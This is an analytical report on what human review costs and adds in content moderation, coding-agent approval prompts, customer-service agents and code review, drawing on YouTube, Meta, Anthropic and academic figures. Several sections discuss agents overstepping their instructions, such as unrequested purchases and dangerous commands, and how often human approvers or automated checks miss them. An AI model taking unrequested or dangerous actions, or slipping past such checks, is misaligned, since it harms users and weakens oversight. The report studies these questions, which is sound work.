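| January–March 2020 | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| A later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15% | 0.8% |

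Reinstatements were already rising before reviewers went home near the end of the first quarter of 2020. That quarter's total was about 75% higher than the previous quarter's. Another 75% increase would have brought the total to about 72,000 in the second quarter. The actual number was more than twice that, so the earlier trend probably explains only part of the jump.

The share of removed videos that YouTube took down before anyone had watched them seems to have fallen, even though automatic removal should have been faster. It was at least 58% in late 2019, judging by Android Central's figures, and 42% in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. The software may have been removing older videos that it would previously have left alone, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly it handled new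 ones.

By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. It had previously said it employed roughly 10,000 of them. Tubefilter reports that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said machines couldn't be as precise as people, especially on hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. YouTube had by then run the more automated system for about six months, so its decision to pay for reviewers again suggests it thought they were worth the money, at least with the software of the time.

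### Why neither percentage is the error rate

In the second quarter, about half of the appeals succeeded, but YouTube reversed only 1.4% of its removals. The share of wrong removals probably lies between these figures.

The 50% would be the error rate if the people who appealed were a random sample of everyone who had lost a video. But someone who has uploaded an obvious violation has less reason to appeal than someone who has done nothing wrong. The 1.4% would be the error rate if every wrong removal led to a successful appeal, and many uploaders never appeal. Assuming that the appeal decisions themselves are correct:

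share of removals reversed = error rate × share of wrong removals successfully appealed

The estimated error rate depends on what share of the wrong removals uploaders successfully appealed, which can't be worked out from the appeal counts. The error rate was 2.8% if they successfully appealed half, and 14%, or about 1.6 million videos, if they successfully appealed one in ten.

The share may also have changed when the reviewers left. YouTube decided not to issue strikes for most videos that it removed without human review, so uploaders had less reason to appeal a wrong removal. Fewer appeals would hide some of the increase in errors. But YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have sped up reinstatements. It had also removed some of the reinstated videos in the previous quarter.

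YouTube lowered its threshold for removing videos at the same time as it withdrew reviewers, so even a perfect count of wrong removals wouldn't measure what the reviewers had contributed. Suppose a classifier flags only videos that it correctly rates as at least 90% likely to break the rules. If YouTube removed them all without review, at most 10% of the removals would be wrong. If it lowered the threshold to 60%, up to 40% of the additional removals could be wrong, and the extra mistakes would be partly due to the lower threshold. If YouTube had chosen to flag fewer videos instead, wrong removals might have fallen, but the loss of reviewers would have left harmful videos online.

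YouTube estimates how much harmful material viewers see by having staff review a random sample of watched videos and calculating the share of views that went to videos that broke its rules. But it had too few reviewers to check the whole sample in the last two weeks of March 2020 and the first two weeks of April, just when its moderation process was changing.

Reinstatements can be a misleading measure of error, as they were at Instagram. Its owner, Facebook (now Meta), also relied more on software that spring, but largely stopped considering appeals. According to EFF, a US digital rights group, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts as terrorist content in the first quarter and restored 690, including 500 after an appeal. In the second quarter it removed more than 380,000, received no appeals and restored 70. The almost tenfold fall in reinstatements is therefore not evidence that moderation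 became more accurate. Of the 8.7 million posts removed as terrorist content on Facebook itself that quarter, when there were few appeals, the company restored 533,000 on its own initiative.

Sampling removals at random avoids this problem. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people recheck a sample of the posts the company acted on to calculate the share that broke the rules. Sometimes two people check each post, and a third settles disagreements. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta adds that these mistakes made up less than 0.1% of all posts. But people produced hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million mistakes.

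If YouTube's error rate in the second quarter of 2020 had been as high as Meta's was in 2025, YouTube would have wrongly removed more than a million videos that quarter, about seven times as many as it reinstated. The two companies' rules and software differ, so this comparison only illustrates how many mistakes an appeals process can miss.

### What reviewers cost

If YouTube's 10,000 reviewers all worked full time, about 2,000 hours a year, for $15 an hour, their annual pay would be roughly $300 million. They would have worked five million hours per quarter, or around 50 minutes for each video removed in early 2020. Most of that time presumably went to material that stayed online, so the cost of a removal includes the cost of checking many harmless posts. Users flagged videos more than 30 million times in the last quarter of 2017, although many of those flags may have concerned the same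 videos.

Reviewers' pay varies greatly because platforms hire contractors in many countries. Former contractors in Kenya alleged that they had earned as little as $1.50 an hour reviewing graphic material for Meta, according to HuffPost Greece's *Meta*, an article on the company's later staff cuts. Some also described post-traumatic stress disorder. Wages don't reflect such harm unless a court or a contract makes the company pay for it, so a low wage bill can understate the gross cost of review.

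In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of individual decisions. They work for Zefr, which helps advertisers keep their adverts away from unsuitable videos. Zefr's professional reviewers classified 1,500 videos for $974, or 65 cents each, watching no more than the first minute of each. Zefr did not publish the hourly wage, but at $20 an hour, 65 cents would pay for about two minutes of work.

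### Models and people on the same videos

Levi and colleagues gave the same videos to six AI models that can process images and text. The videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in about a dozen languages. Each model had to decide whether a video showed drugs, alcohol or tobacco; showed death, injury or war; or was made for children, which matters to alcohol brands, for example.

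Precision here is the share of flagged videos that were risky, and recall is the share of risky videos that the reviewer flagged. The error counts below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| | Precision | Recall | Cost per video | Safe videos flagged | Risky videos missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 98% | 97% | 65 cents | 13 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 3.8 cents | 154 | 19 |
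| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 1.8 cents | 117 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 28 cents | 47 | 143 |

Human reviewers cost about 35 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and made about a quarter as many mistakes. Using them cost an extra $946 and avoided about 118 errors, or about $8 per error avoided. If the average mistake costs a company less than that, replacing the reviewers with the model saves money but lowers accuracy.

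The models had trouble with context. Two of them classified a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer" as drug-related, and all six made the same mistake with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. But all six recognised a fictional serial killer whom a human reviewer had missed.

The scoring favoured the human reviewers. Their own labels served as the correct answers, and a senior colleague had checked only part of the sample. Any mistake the colleague didn't catch counted as correct for the reviewer and as an error for a model that gave a different label. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

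More than half of the videos in the test were risky, a far higher share than on a real platform. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 videos were risky and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite kept the same error rates. It would flag about 95 risky videos and 1,700 safe ones, so about 5% of its flags would be right. About a third of the human reviewers' flags would be right. The safe videos in the test were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so both would do better in practice. Still, a model with 87% precision on a balanced sample could delete a lot of harmless material if nobody checked its flags.

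A company can also pay people to review only the cases that the model is likely to get wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to select these cases, also developed partly at Zefr. The moderation model answers yes or no, or indicates that the evidence or the rule is unclear. A second, simpler model uses this answer, the probabilities behind it and the first model's stated confidence to predict how likely the first model is to be right. If that likelihood falls below a threshold, the case goes to a person. A senior reviewer can decide cases where the evidence is unclear, and the company can rewrite unclear rules, which may save reviews later.

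Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an undetected mistake from the business Zefr would lose when customers left, and set the cost of a review at about 64% of that amount. At this ratio, most reviews aren't worth paying for. For example, a model might get 150 of 1,000 videos wrong, with each mistake costing $1 and each review 64 cents. Relying on the model alone would cost $150, while having a perfect reviewer check everything would cost $640. If the company sends 100 videos for review and the model got 80 of them wrong, it pays $64 for review and $70 for the remaining mistakes, or $134 in total. If the model got only 50 of the 100 wrong, the total is $164, which is more than the cost of using no reviewers.

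How many reviewers a platform employs depends heavily on who is harmed by moderation mistakes. Zefr's estimate includes lost customers. EFF points out that automated filters also delete evidence of war crimes, which mostly harms people who are not the platform's customers. A platform that considers only its own losses will therefore employ fewer reviewers than would be best for society.

### Platforms that cut reviewers

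TikTok planned to cut several hundred jobs at a UK office of about 2,500 people, according to Mezha's *TikTok звільняє сотні модераторів через впровадження ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that relays PCMag. Automation already removed more than 85% of the material that broke TikTok's rules, but that share does not measure how often the software is wrong.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. According to a Financial Times investigation, language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and the company planned to raise the share to about 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of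 human reviewers* (2026) both summarise the investigation.

The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that it is cutting reviewers to save money, and the figure is a forecast, not an audited result. Savings that large imply a very large workforce or a high cost per person. One billion dollars would pay 33,000 reviewers earning $30,000 a year, or more than 300,000 at the wage alleged in Kenya. The forecast may include contractors' overheads and profits, or savings outside moderation. The savings should also be net of the cost of running the models, which at Zefr was small compared with wages.

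Meta says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. Readers can't tell how large the improvement is without knowing how often people err. If reviewers got 10 of every 100 decisions wrong, the models would get 8.7 wrong. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports larger gains in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, where AI found more than twice as many violations as people and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta gives no sample sizes for these tests, and it may have started with the categories where automation works best.

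Meta's regular precision estimates are stronger evidence, because they cover most of its enforcement. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Neither figure is lower than in the third quarter of 2025, so wrong removals did not visibly become more common as the models took over more of the work. But much else changed over those months, and Meta does not separate automated decisions from human ones. An average can also hide a serious failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled wrong removals in late 2025.

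Precision also doesn't measure how many harmful posts the platform misses. On Facebook, nudity and sexual content fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the decline to language models, but it had said in March that its next reports would use AI to help measure this share, so part of the decline could reflect the new method. Violent and graphic content became more common on both platforms, and Meta attributes that increase to world events.

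A platform can reduce wrong removals by removing less. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025 and then claimed about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States, without explaining how it calculated the figure. Engadget covered the aftermath under the headline *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. YouTube, by contrast, had removed more in 2020. A fair comparison of moderation systems has to count both wrong removals and violating content left up.

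Some Meta employees are less confident than the company. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, quotes staff who say that layoffs cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds and that the tools make more mistakes outside English. A monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group counts only the cases it learns of, and the number may have risen because more people knew where to report them. Both the staff accounts and Meta's test results come from people with something at stake.

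Cutting reviewers may also make the software worse over time. The Decoder reports that Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, and YouTube says human review is necessary to train its systems. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI can only draw on the past, so communities still need people to interpret their values and hear appeals. When a new slang term or conspiracy theory appears, a person first has to decide how the rules apply to it. A company could get much of this information from a few reviewers who handle new and difficult cases, at far less cost than reviewing everything.

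### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically, but they may not decide users' complaints by automated means alone. Qualified staff must supervise those decisions. Platforms other than small ones must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, including complaints from people who reported a post that the platform left online. The Act doesn't specify how much time a person must spend on each case, so a platform could try to comply by having employees routinely approve a machine's proposed answers.

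Reviewing only the removals that users appeal is a form of after-the-fact review, and it greatly reduces the number of cases people have to examine. On YouTube's figures for the second quarter of 2020, they would decide 325,000 appeals instead of at least 11.4 million removals. At Zefr's 65 cents per decision, reviewing every removal would cost about $7.4 million. If each appeal took five times as much work, deciding all of them would cost about $1.1 million. But wrongly removed posts would stay offline until an appeal was decided, or permanently if the user never appealed. The delay matters most for news.

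The Act also requires platforms to give users a reason when they remove or restrict a post, and to send a copy of that reason to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry includes whether software detected the post, whether the decision was automated, and the dates of the post and the restriction. Researchers can use the dates to compare how quickly people and software acted, as long as they account for people getting the harder cases.

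The database doesn't show whether a decision was right. Platforms must separately report how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. They must also give indicators of their software's accuracy, and the largest platforms must report how many people work on moderation in each EU language. As at YouTube, reversals are a weak measure of accuracy because they depend on who complains. To learn what human review adds, a platform would have to recheck random samples of automated and human decisions on similar posts and publish the error rate for each.

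## Approval prompts in coding and business agents

A content moderator decides on one post at a time, but someone who supervises an AI agent may face dozens of decisions during a single task, because the agent asks permission for many of its small steps. Anthropic reports that business customers who let software approve these steps in Claude Code, its programming agent, ship about 25% more code changes. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the users chose the setting themselves. For agents that deal with customers, claims or payments, there is almost no controlled evidence of what human approval costs.

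### How one task becomes dozens of prompts

A user might ask an agent to fix an error in an online shop's checkout page. The agent searches the code, edits a file and runs the tests. If a test fails, it edits a second file and runs them again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions and each led to around ten actions, or about 40 actions per session. Some instructions led to more than 100.

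Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before changing any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. If 20 of 40 actions were file changes or commands, the user would see 20 approval prompts. Experts would see more prompts per instruction than novices, since an expert's instruction led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five.

Two experiments with simulated tasks measured how long people took to answer approval prompts. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve or deny each of 18 actions spent about eight seconds on each. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), the median for an ordinary prompt was 16 seconds. Anthropic says developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions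 a day. At these speeds, 100 decisions would take 13 to 27 minutes, or 3 to 6% of an eight-hour day.

The time an agent spends waiting for approval can be a much larger loss. If an agent works for five minutes between prompts and the user takes five minutes to notice each one, the agent is idle half the time. Vorwerck (2026) claims in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's blog, that automated approval lets Claude work nine times as long between interruptions. The agent in this example would then be idle 10% of the time and do 1.8 times as much work per hour. The user loses less if they have other useful work to do in the meantime. But an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving car company, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 pm worked until 5 am and had three code changes ready in the morning. If it had stopped for approval at 10:15 and he had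 not noticed until morning, he would have lost nearly the whole night's work.

### Approving everything or switching the prompts off

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of single actions, slightly more than the 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because they can compare a plan with what they wanted. The effect of a single command is often harder to see. The 2026 study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and classed the approval prompt as uninformative in 31 of them.

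Users may spend as much time per rejection on plans as on prompts, even though they reject plans far more often. A user who rejects 3% of prompts answers about 33 per rejection, which takes about four and a half minutes at eight seconds each. If reading a plan takes two minutes, a user who rejects 39% of plans spends about five minutes per rejection. Checking plans is the better use of time only if rejecting a plan prevents more wasted or harmful work than rejecting a prompt. It probably does, because a bad plan can spoil the whole task, but many users presumably reject a plan just to refine it.

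Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they watch the agent's work and step in when something goes wrong.

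Some of them may be tired of clicking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Some users in the file study accepted the risk of switching prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. A firm that requires prompts may therefore lose less time to them than it expects, but also get less protection.

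### What 25% more pull requests would mean

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, an alternative to manual approval, the default for most plans. Software checks actions that could do harm, lets the safe ones proceed and blocks the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

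Among Team and Enterprise customers, Anthropic says, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues usually review before accepting. If prompts explain the whole difference, a developer who ships 100 pull requests with prompts would ship 125 without them. Keeping the prompts would then cost 25 out of a possible 125, or 20% of output. Other assumptions give very different answers:

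| Assumption | Gain from automated approval | Output lost by keeping prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts explain the whole difference | 25% | 20% |
| Adopters would have shipped 15% more anyway | 9% | 8% |
| Adopters would have shipped 25% more anyway | none | none |
| Prompts explain the difference, but a quarter of the comparison group's work already ran without them | 36% | 27% |

The results in the second and third rows could reflect selection. Developers who write a lot of code with agents have the most to gain from auto mode, and they would probably have shipped more pull requests even without it. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it compared adopters with other users or with their own earlier output, or whether it adjusted for how much they used the agent.

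The last row allows for an error in the other direction. If some people in the comparison group had switched their prompts off, they already had much of the benefit, and the comparison understates how much full manual approval would reduce output. The row assumes that switching prompts off raises output as much as auto mode does.

Answering prompts takes 3 to 6% of the day, which is too little to account for a 20% loss. Most of the loss would have to come from agents waiting for an answer, or from developers avoiding long tasks or avoiding running several agents at once. That is plausible at Nuro, where the engineer runs three or four sessions in parallel, but much less so for a developer who watches one agent.

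A 20% loss is therefore a reasonable high estimate of the gross loss from prompts in programming, though the true figure could be higher or close to zero. The estimate also counts pull requests, and developers can raise that count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Losing 20% of pull requests would reduce a firm's revenue by 20% only if every other part of the business depended on them in the same proportion.

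### The test with dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people notice a harmful request. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts imply the following overlap:

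| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tester who reviewed every command in addition to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and each prompt took eight seconds to answer, testers working without auto mode would need about 16 hours to stop one dangerous command, which is roughly $980 at $60 an hour. To stop one that auto mode had missed, they would need about 390 hours, or roughly $23,000. The frequency and the wage are invented, but the 24-fold difference depends only on the counts of dangerous commands stopped. Much of the value of human approval disappears once a firm has a good automated check, unless people are more attentive than these testers were.

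People may well review commands more carefully in their own work. The testers had no project to protect, so approving was the quickest way to finish. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people get worse at reviewing as sessions lengthen. But if the testers who approved fastest also got through the most prompts, fatigue explains only part of the decline.

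People did much better in the two academic experiments. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions, and those who saw an ordinary prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of the unsafe requests. But 7 of 18 and 6 of 12 requests in those experiments were bad, respectively, and people who see a bad request every few minutes have good reason to read the next one. Anthropic's testers and the Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings had no such reason, so the 13.6% may be closer to what happens in daily use.

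Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had again chosen their own mode, and the percentages depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's rate of serious harm would look lower.

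The automated check makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, told Vorwerck that he reviews such changes himself. The programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog in August 2026 that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he pointed to the 11% of commands that auto mode missed and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

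### Help during long research tasks

Besides giving permission, people step in to help an agent succeed. In a sample of Claude Code's pauses, 11% were requests for approval or confirmation, and 35% offered the user a choice between approaches. A firm that removes approval prompts therefore still needs people for much of the remaining work.

This is especially true of long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, its researchers' agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

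OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took or how many tasks would have failed without them, and both affect how much time was saved overall. But interventions of this kind could easily save more time than they take. If people had spent 15 minutes on each of 55 six-hour tasks, they would have put in about 14 hours to complete 330 hours of work. Even if four-fifths of the tasks would have succeeded anyway, the help would have saved 66 hours of work.

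Human interventions may become less frequent. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But approving every step gets harder as people use more agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday, so to approve every step, the average researcher would have had to follow about three agents at once.

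### Agents in customer service, purchasing and office work

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's API in early 2026. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most, which may be one reason for the lack of experiments on business agents. A clean test would randomly assign similar cases to the same agent with or without required human approval. No such test exists for claims, finance or purchasing in a working business, and the closest field experiment, in customer service, made a different comparison.

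*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that answered standard questions, and to handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. Supervisors could watch the agent's chats and take them over, and software alerted them when a chat seemed to be going wrong, but they didn't approve each message.

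With the agent, chats were shorter on average, and customers were about as likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem. But ratings fell substantially for the chats the agent was allowed to handle, which were less than a tenth of the total. When supervisors took over because the agent couldn't solve a problem, they kept quality up. They put in less effort and did less well when the software called them in because a customer was already annoyed. It helped when supervisors took over sooner.

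The experiment compared a supervised AI agent with a person working alone. No group had the agent without a supervisor, so the results can't show what supervision cost or how much further ratings would have fallen without it. The randomised car-loan experiment had a similar limitation.

Yan's experiment compares different amounts of human approval, but in a simulation. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a day of emails, travel and small purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks participants had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

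| | Person approves every action | Software approves some actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 18 | 10 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |

Automated approval removed 44% of the prompts but only 16% of the time, perhaps because the software dealt with the easiest decisions. About 0.4 more unrequested actions per person also went through. People approved every one of these, because the software had referred all seven unrequested actions to them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes dividing the time a tool saves by the additional errors that get through, which gives the time lost per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. Here the result is about 55 seconds, and cancelling an unwanted purchase usually takes longer. However, participants with automated approval also completed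 about 0.3 more necessary actions each. The two groups had 34 and 44 people, so chance could explain differences this small.

A third group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules still led to a prompt. The share of unrequested activity they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who had to approve each action. Preset limits may work better when a specialist writes them, as at a broker, than when users write their own.

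Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge simulated agents' requests involving email, documents and purchasing, and varied how much information the prompts showed. Some requests looked harmless but would have broken the user's instructions because of something the agent had done earlier.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
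|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16 seconds | 55% | 92% |
| Exact details of the action | 23 seconds | 43% | 90% |
| Details, instructions and full history | 39 seconds | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect explained | 33 seconds | 24% | 86% |

The fullest explanation doubled the time per decision and cut unsafe approvals by more than half. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, a firm that switched from short descriptions to full explanations would use about 90 more minutes of reviewers' time and refuse about 19 more legitimate requests for each additional unsafe request it stopped. That may be worthwhile for large payments, but probably not for calendar entries.

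A firm can save this effort by asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a reviewer would get about one prompt for every three tasks of 40 actions each. The firm would still need a reliable way to recognise irreversible actions, and Anthropic used its own model to classify actions for the estimate.

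Finished business documents take far longer to review than single actions. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, experts needed an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work, at a cost of $86. The test estimates the gain in speed when people review every attempt and the model tries again until one is good enough:

speed-up = time by hand × pass rate / (model's time + review time)

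Lijo calculates that review alone limits the speed-up from OpenAI's GPT-5 to 3.6 times, which implies that the tasks took about six and a half hours by hand. If 39% of attempts pass, an expert has to review 2.6 attempts on average to get one that passes. That takes about 280 minutes, so using the model is only 1.4 times as fast as doing the task by hand. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out review.

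GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models probably pass more often. Even if a model always passed, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times unless experts could check its work faster. But *GDPval* leaves out the time that firms already spend reviewing people's work. If a supervisor normally spends an hour checking each human-written document, the whole process takes about seven and a half hours without AI, and the limit rises to about 4.1 times.

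## Code review at a company that doubled its output

After a coding agent finishes a task, the only human decision left is usually a colleague's review of the pull request. At one software company that doubled its output per developer with AI, the reviewers could not keep up. The company let people review a smaller share of the changes, often without leaving comments, and had software review most of them. Delays stayed fairly short and crude measures of quality did not worsen, but those measures miss many problems that human reviewers catch.

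### A target of twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer, meaning changes accepted into the company's code. Engineers could use commercial AI coding tools without spending limits. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

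He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. They did not simply compare users with non-users, because early users were already far more productive before they started. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while the comparison group goes from 20 to 22. They would attribute only four of the six extra pull requests to AI, because the other two would probably have come anyway. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It is "staggered" here because developers started in different months, which helps to separate the effect of AI from that of a single event such as the announcement of the target.

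The method assumes that without AI, the developer's output would have changed in the same way as the colleagues' did. Output was flat in the months before developers adopted AI, which supports this assumption. But the method can't rule out that some developers also decided to work differently in the month they started using AI.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of this growth. The study's main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Two stricter methods found an average increase of only 14 to 18%, which could be due to chance, although such averages understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience.

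The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They were active on only about one more day a month. A pull request is only a step towards released software. Nobody measured how much the additional code was worth, but someone had to review it regardless of its cause or value.

### More reviews but fewer comments

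Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. The table applies the two human shares to a company that starts with 100 pull requests a month and increases that number 3.1 times.

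| | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment from a person | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

People therefore reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about two-thirds more, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. These totals fit the pattern for the median reviewer, who still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

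A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but AI-written code does not seem to have needed fewer comments. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written, about 90% of the total by the end, received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Part of the decline in human review was deliberate, because late in the period the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

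### The delay that remained

After the announcement, AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer, from the first saved change to merging or closing, than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Most of the extra time came after a person had started reviewing. Pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think reviewers were engaging more with the code rather than sending it back more often. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways that their size doesn't capture.

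Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, but times improved in early 2026. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall times improved because fewer pull requests received written human comments, not because people reviewed faster. The ten-hour difference between the first and last figures may overstate the slowdown if the company kept detailed human review for its hardest changes.

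### Review rates in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their review records, so researchers can check whether the same thing is happening there. The answer depends heavily on which projects they compare. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied prominent AI projects and found a typical gap of only about eight percentage points. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of AI-written pull requests as *On Autopilot?*, but its counts imply almost no gap within projects that had both kinds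 of pull request.

| | What counts as human review | AI-written | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Review or comment from another person, merged pull requests | 21% | 80% |
| Duma and colleagues | Review by a person, projects with both kinds | 30% | 31% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Formal review by another person, merged in June 2026 | 71% | 79% |

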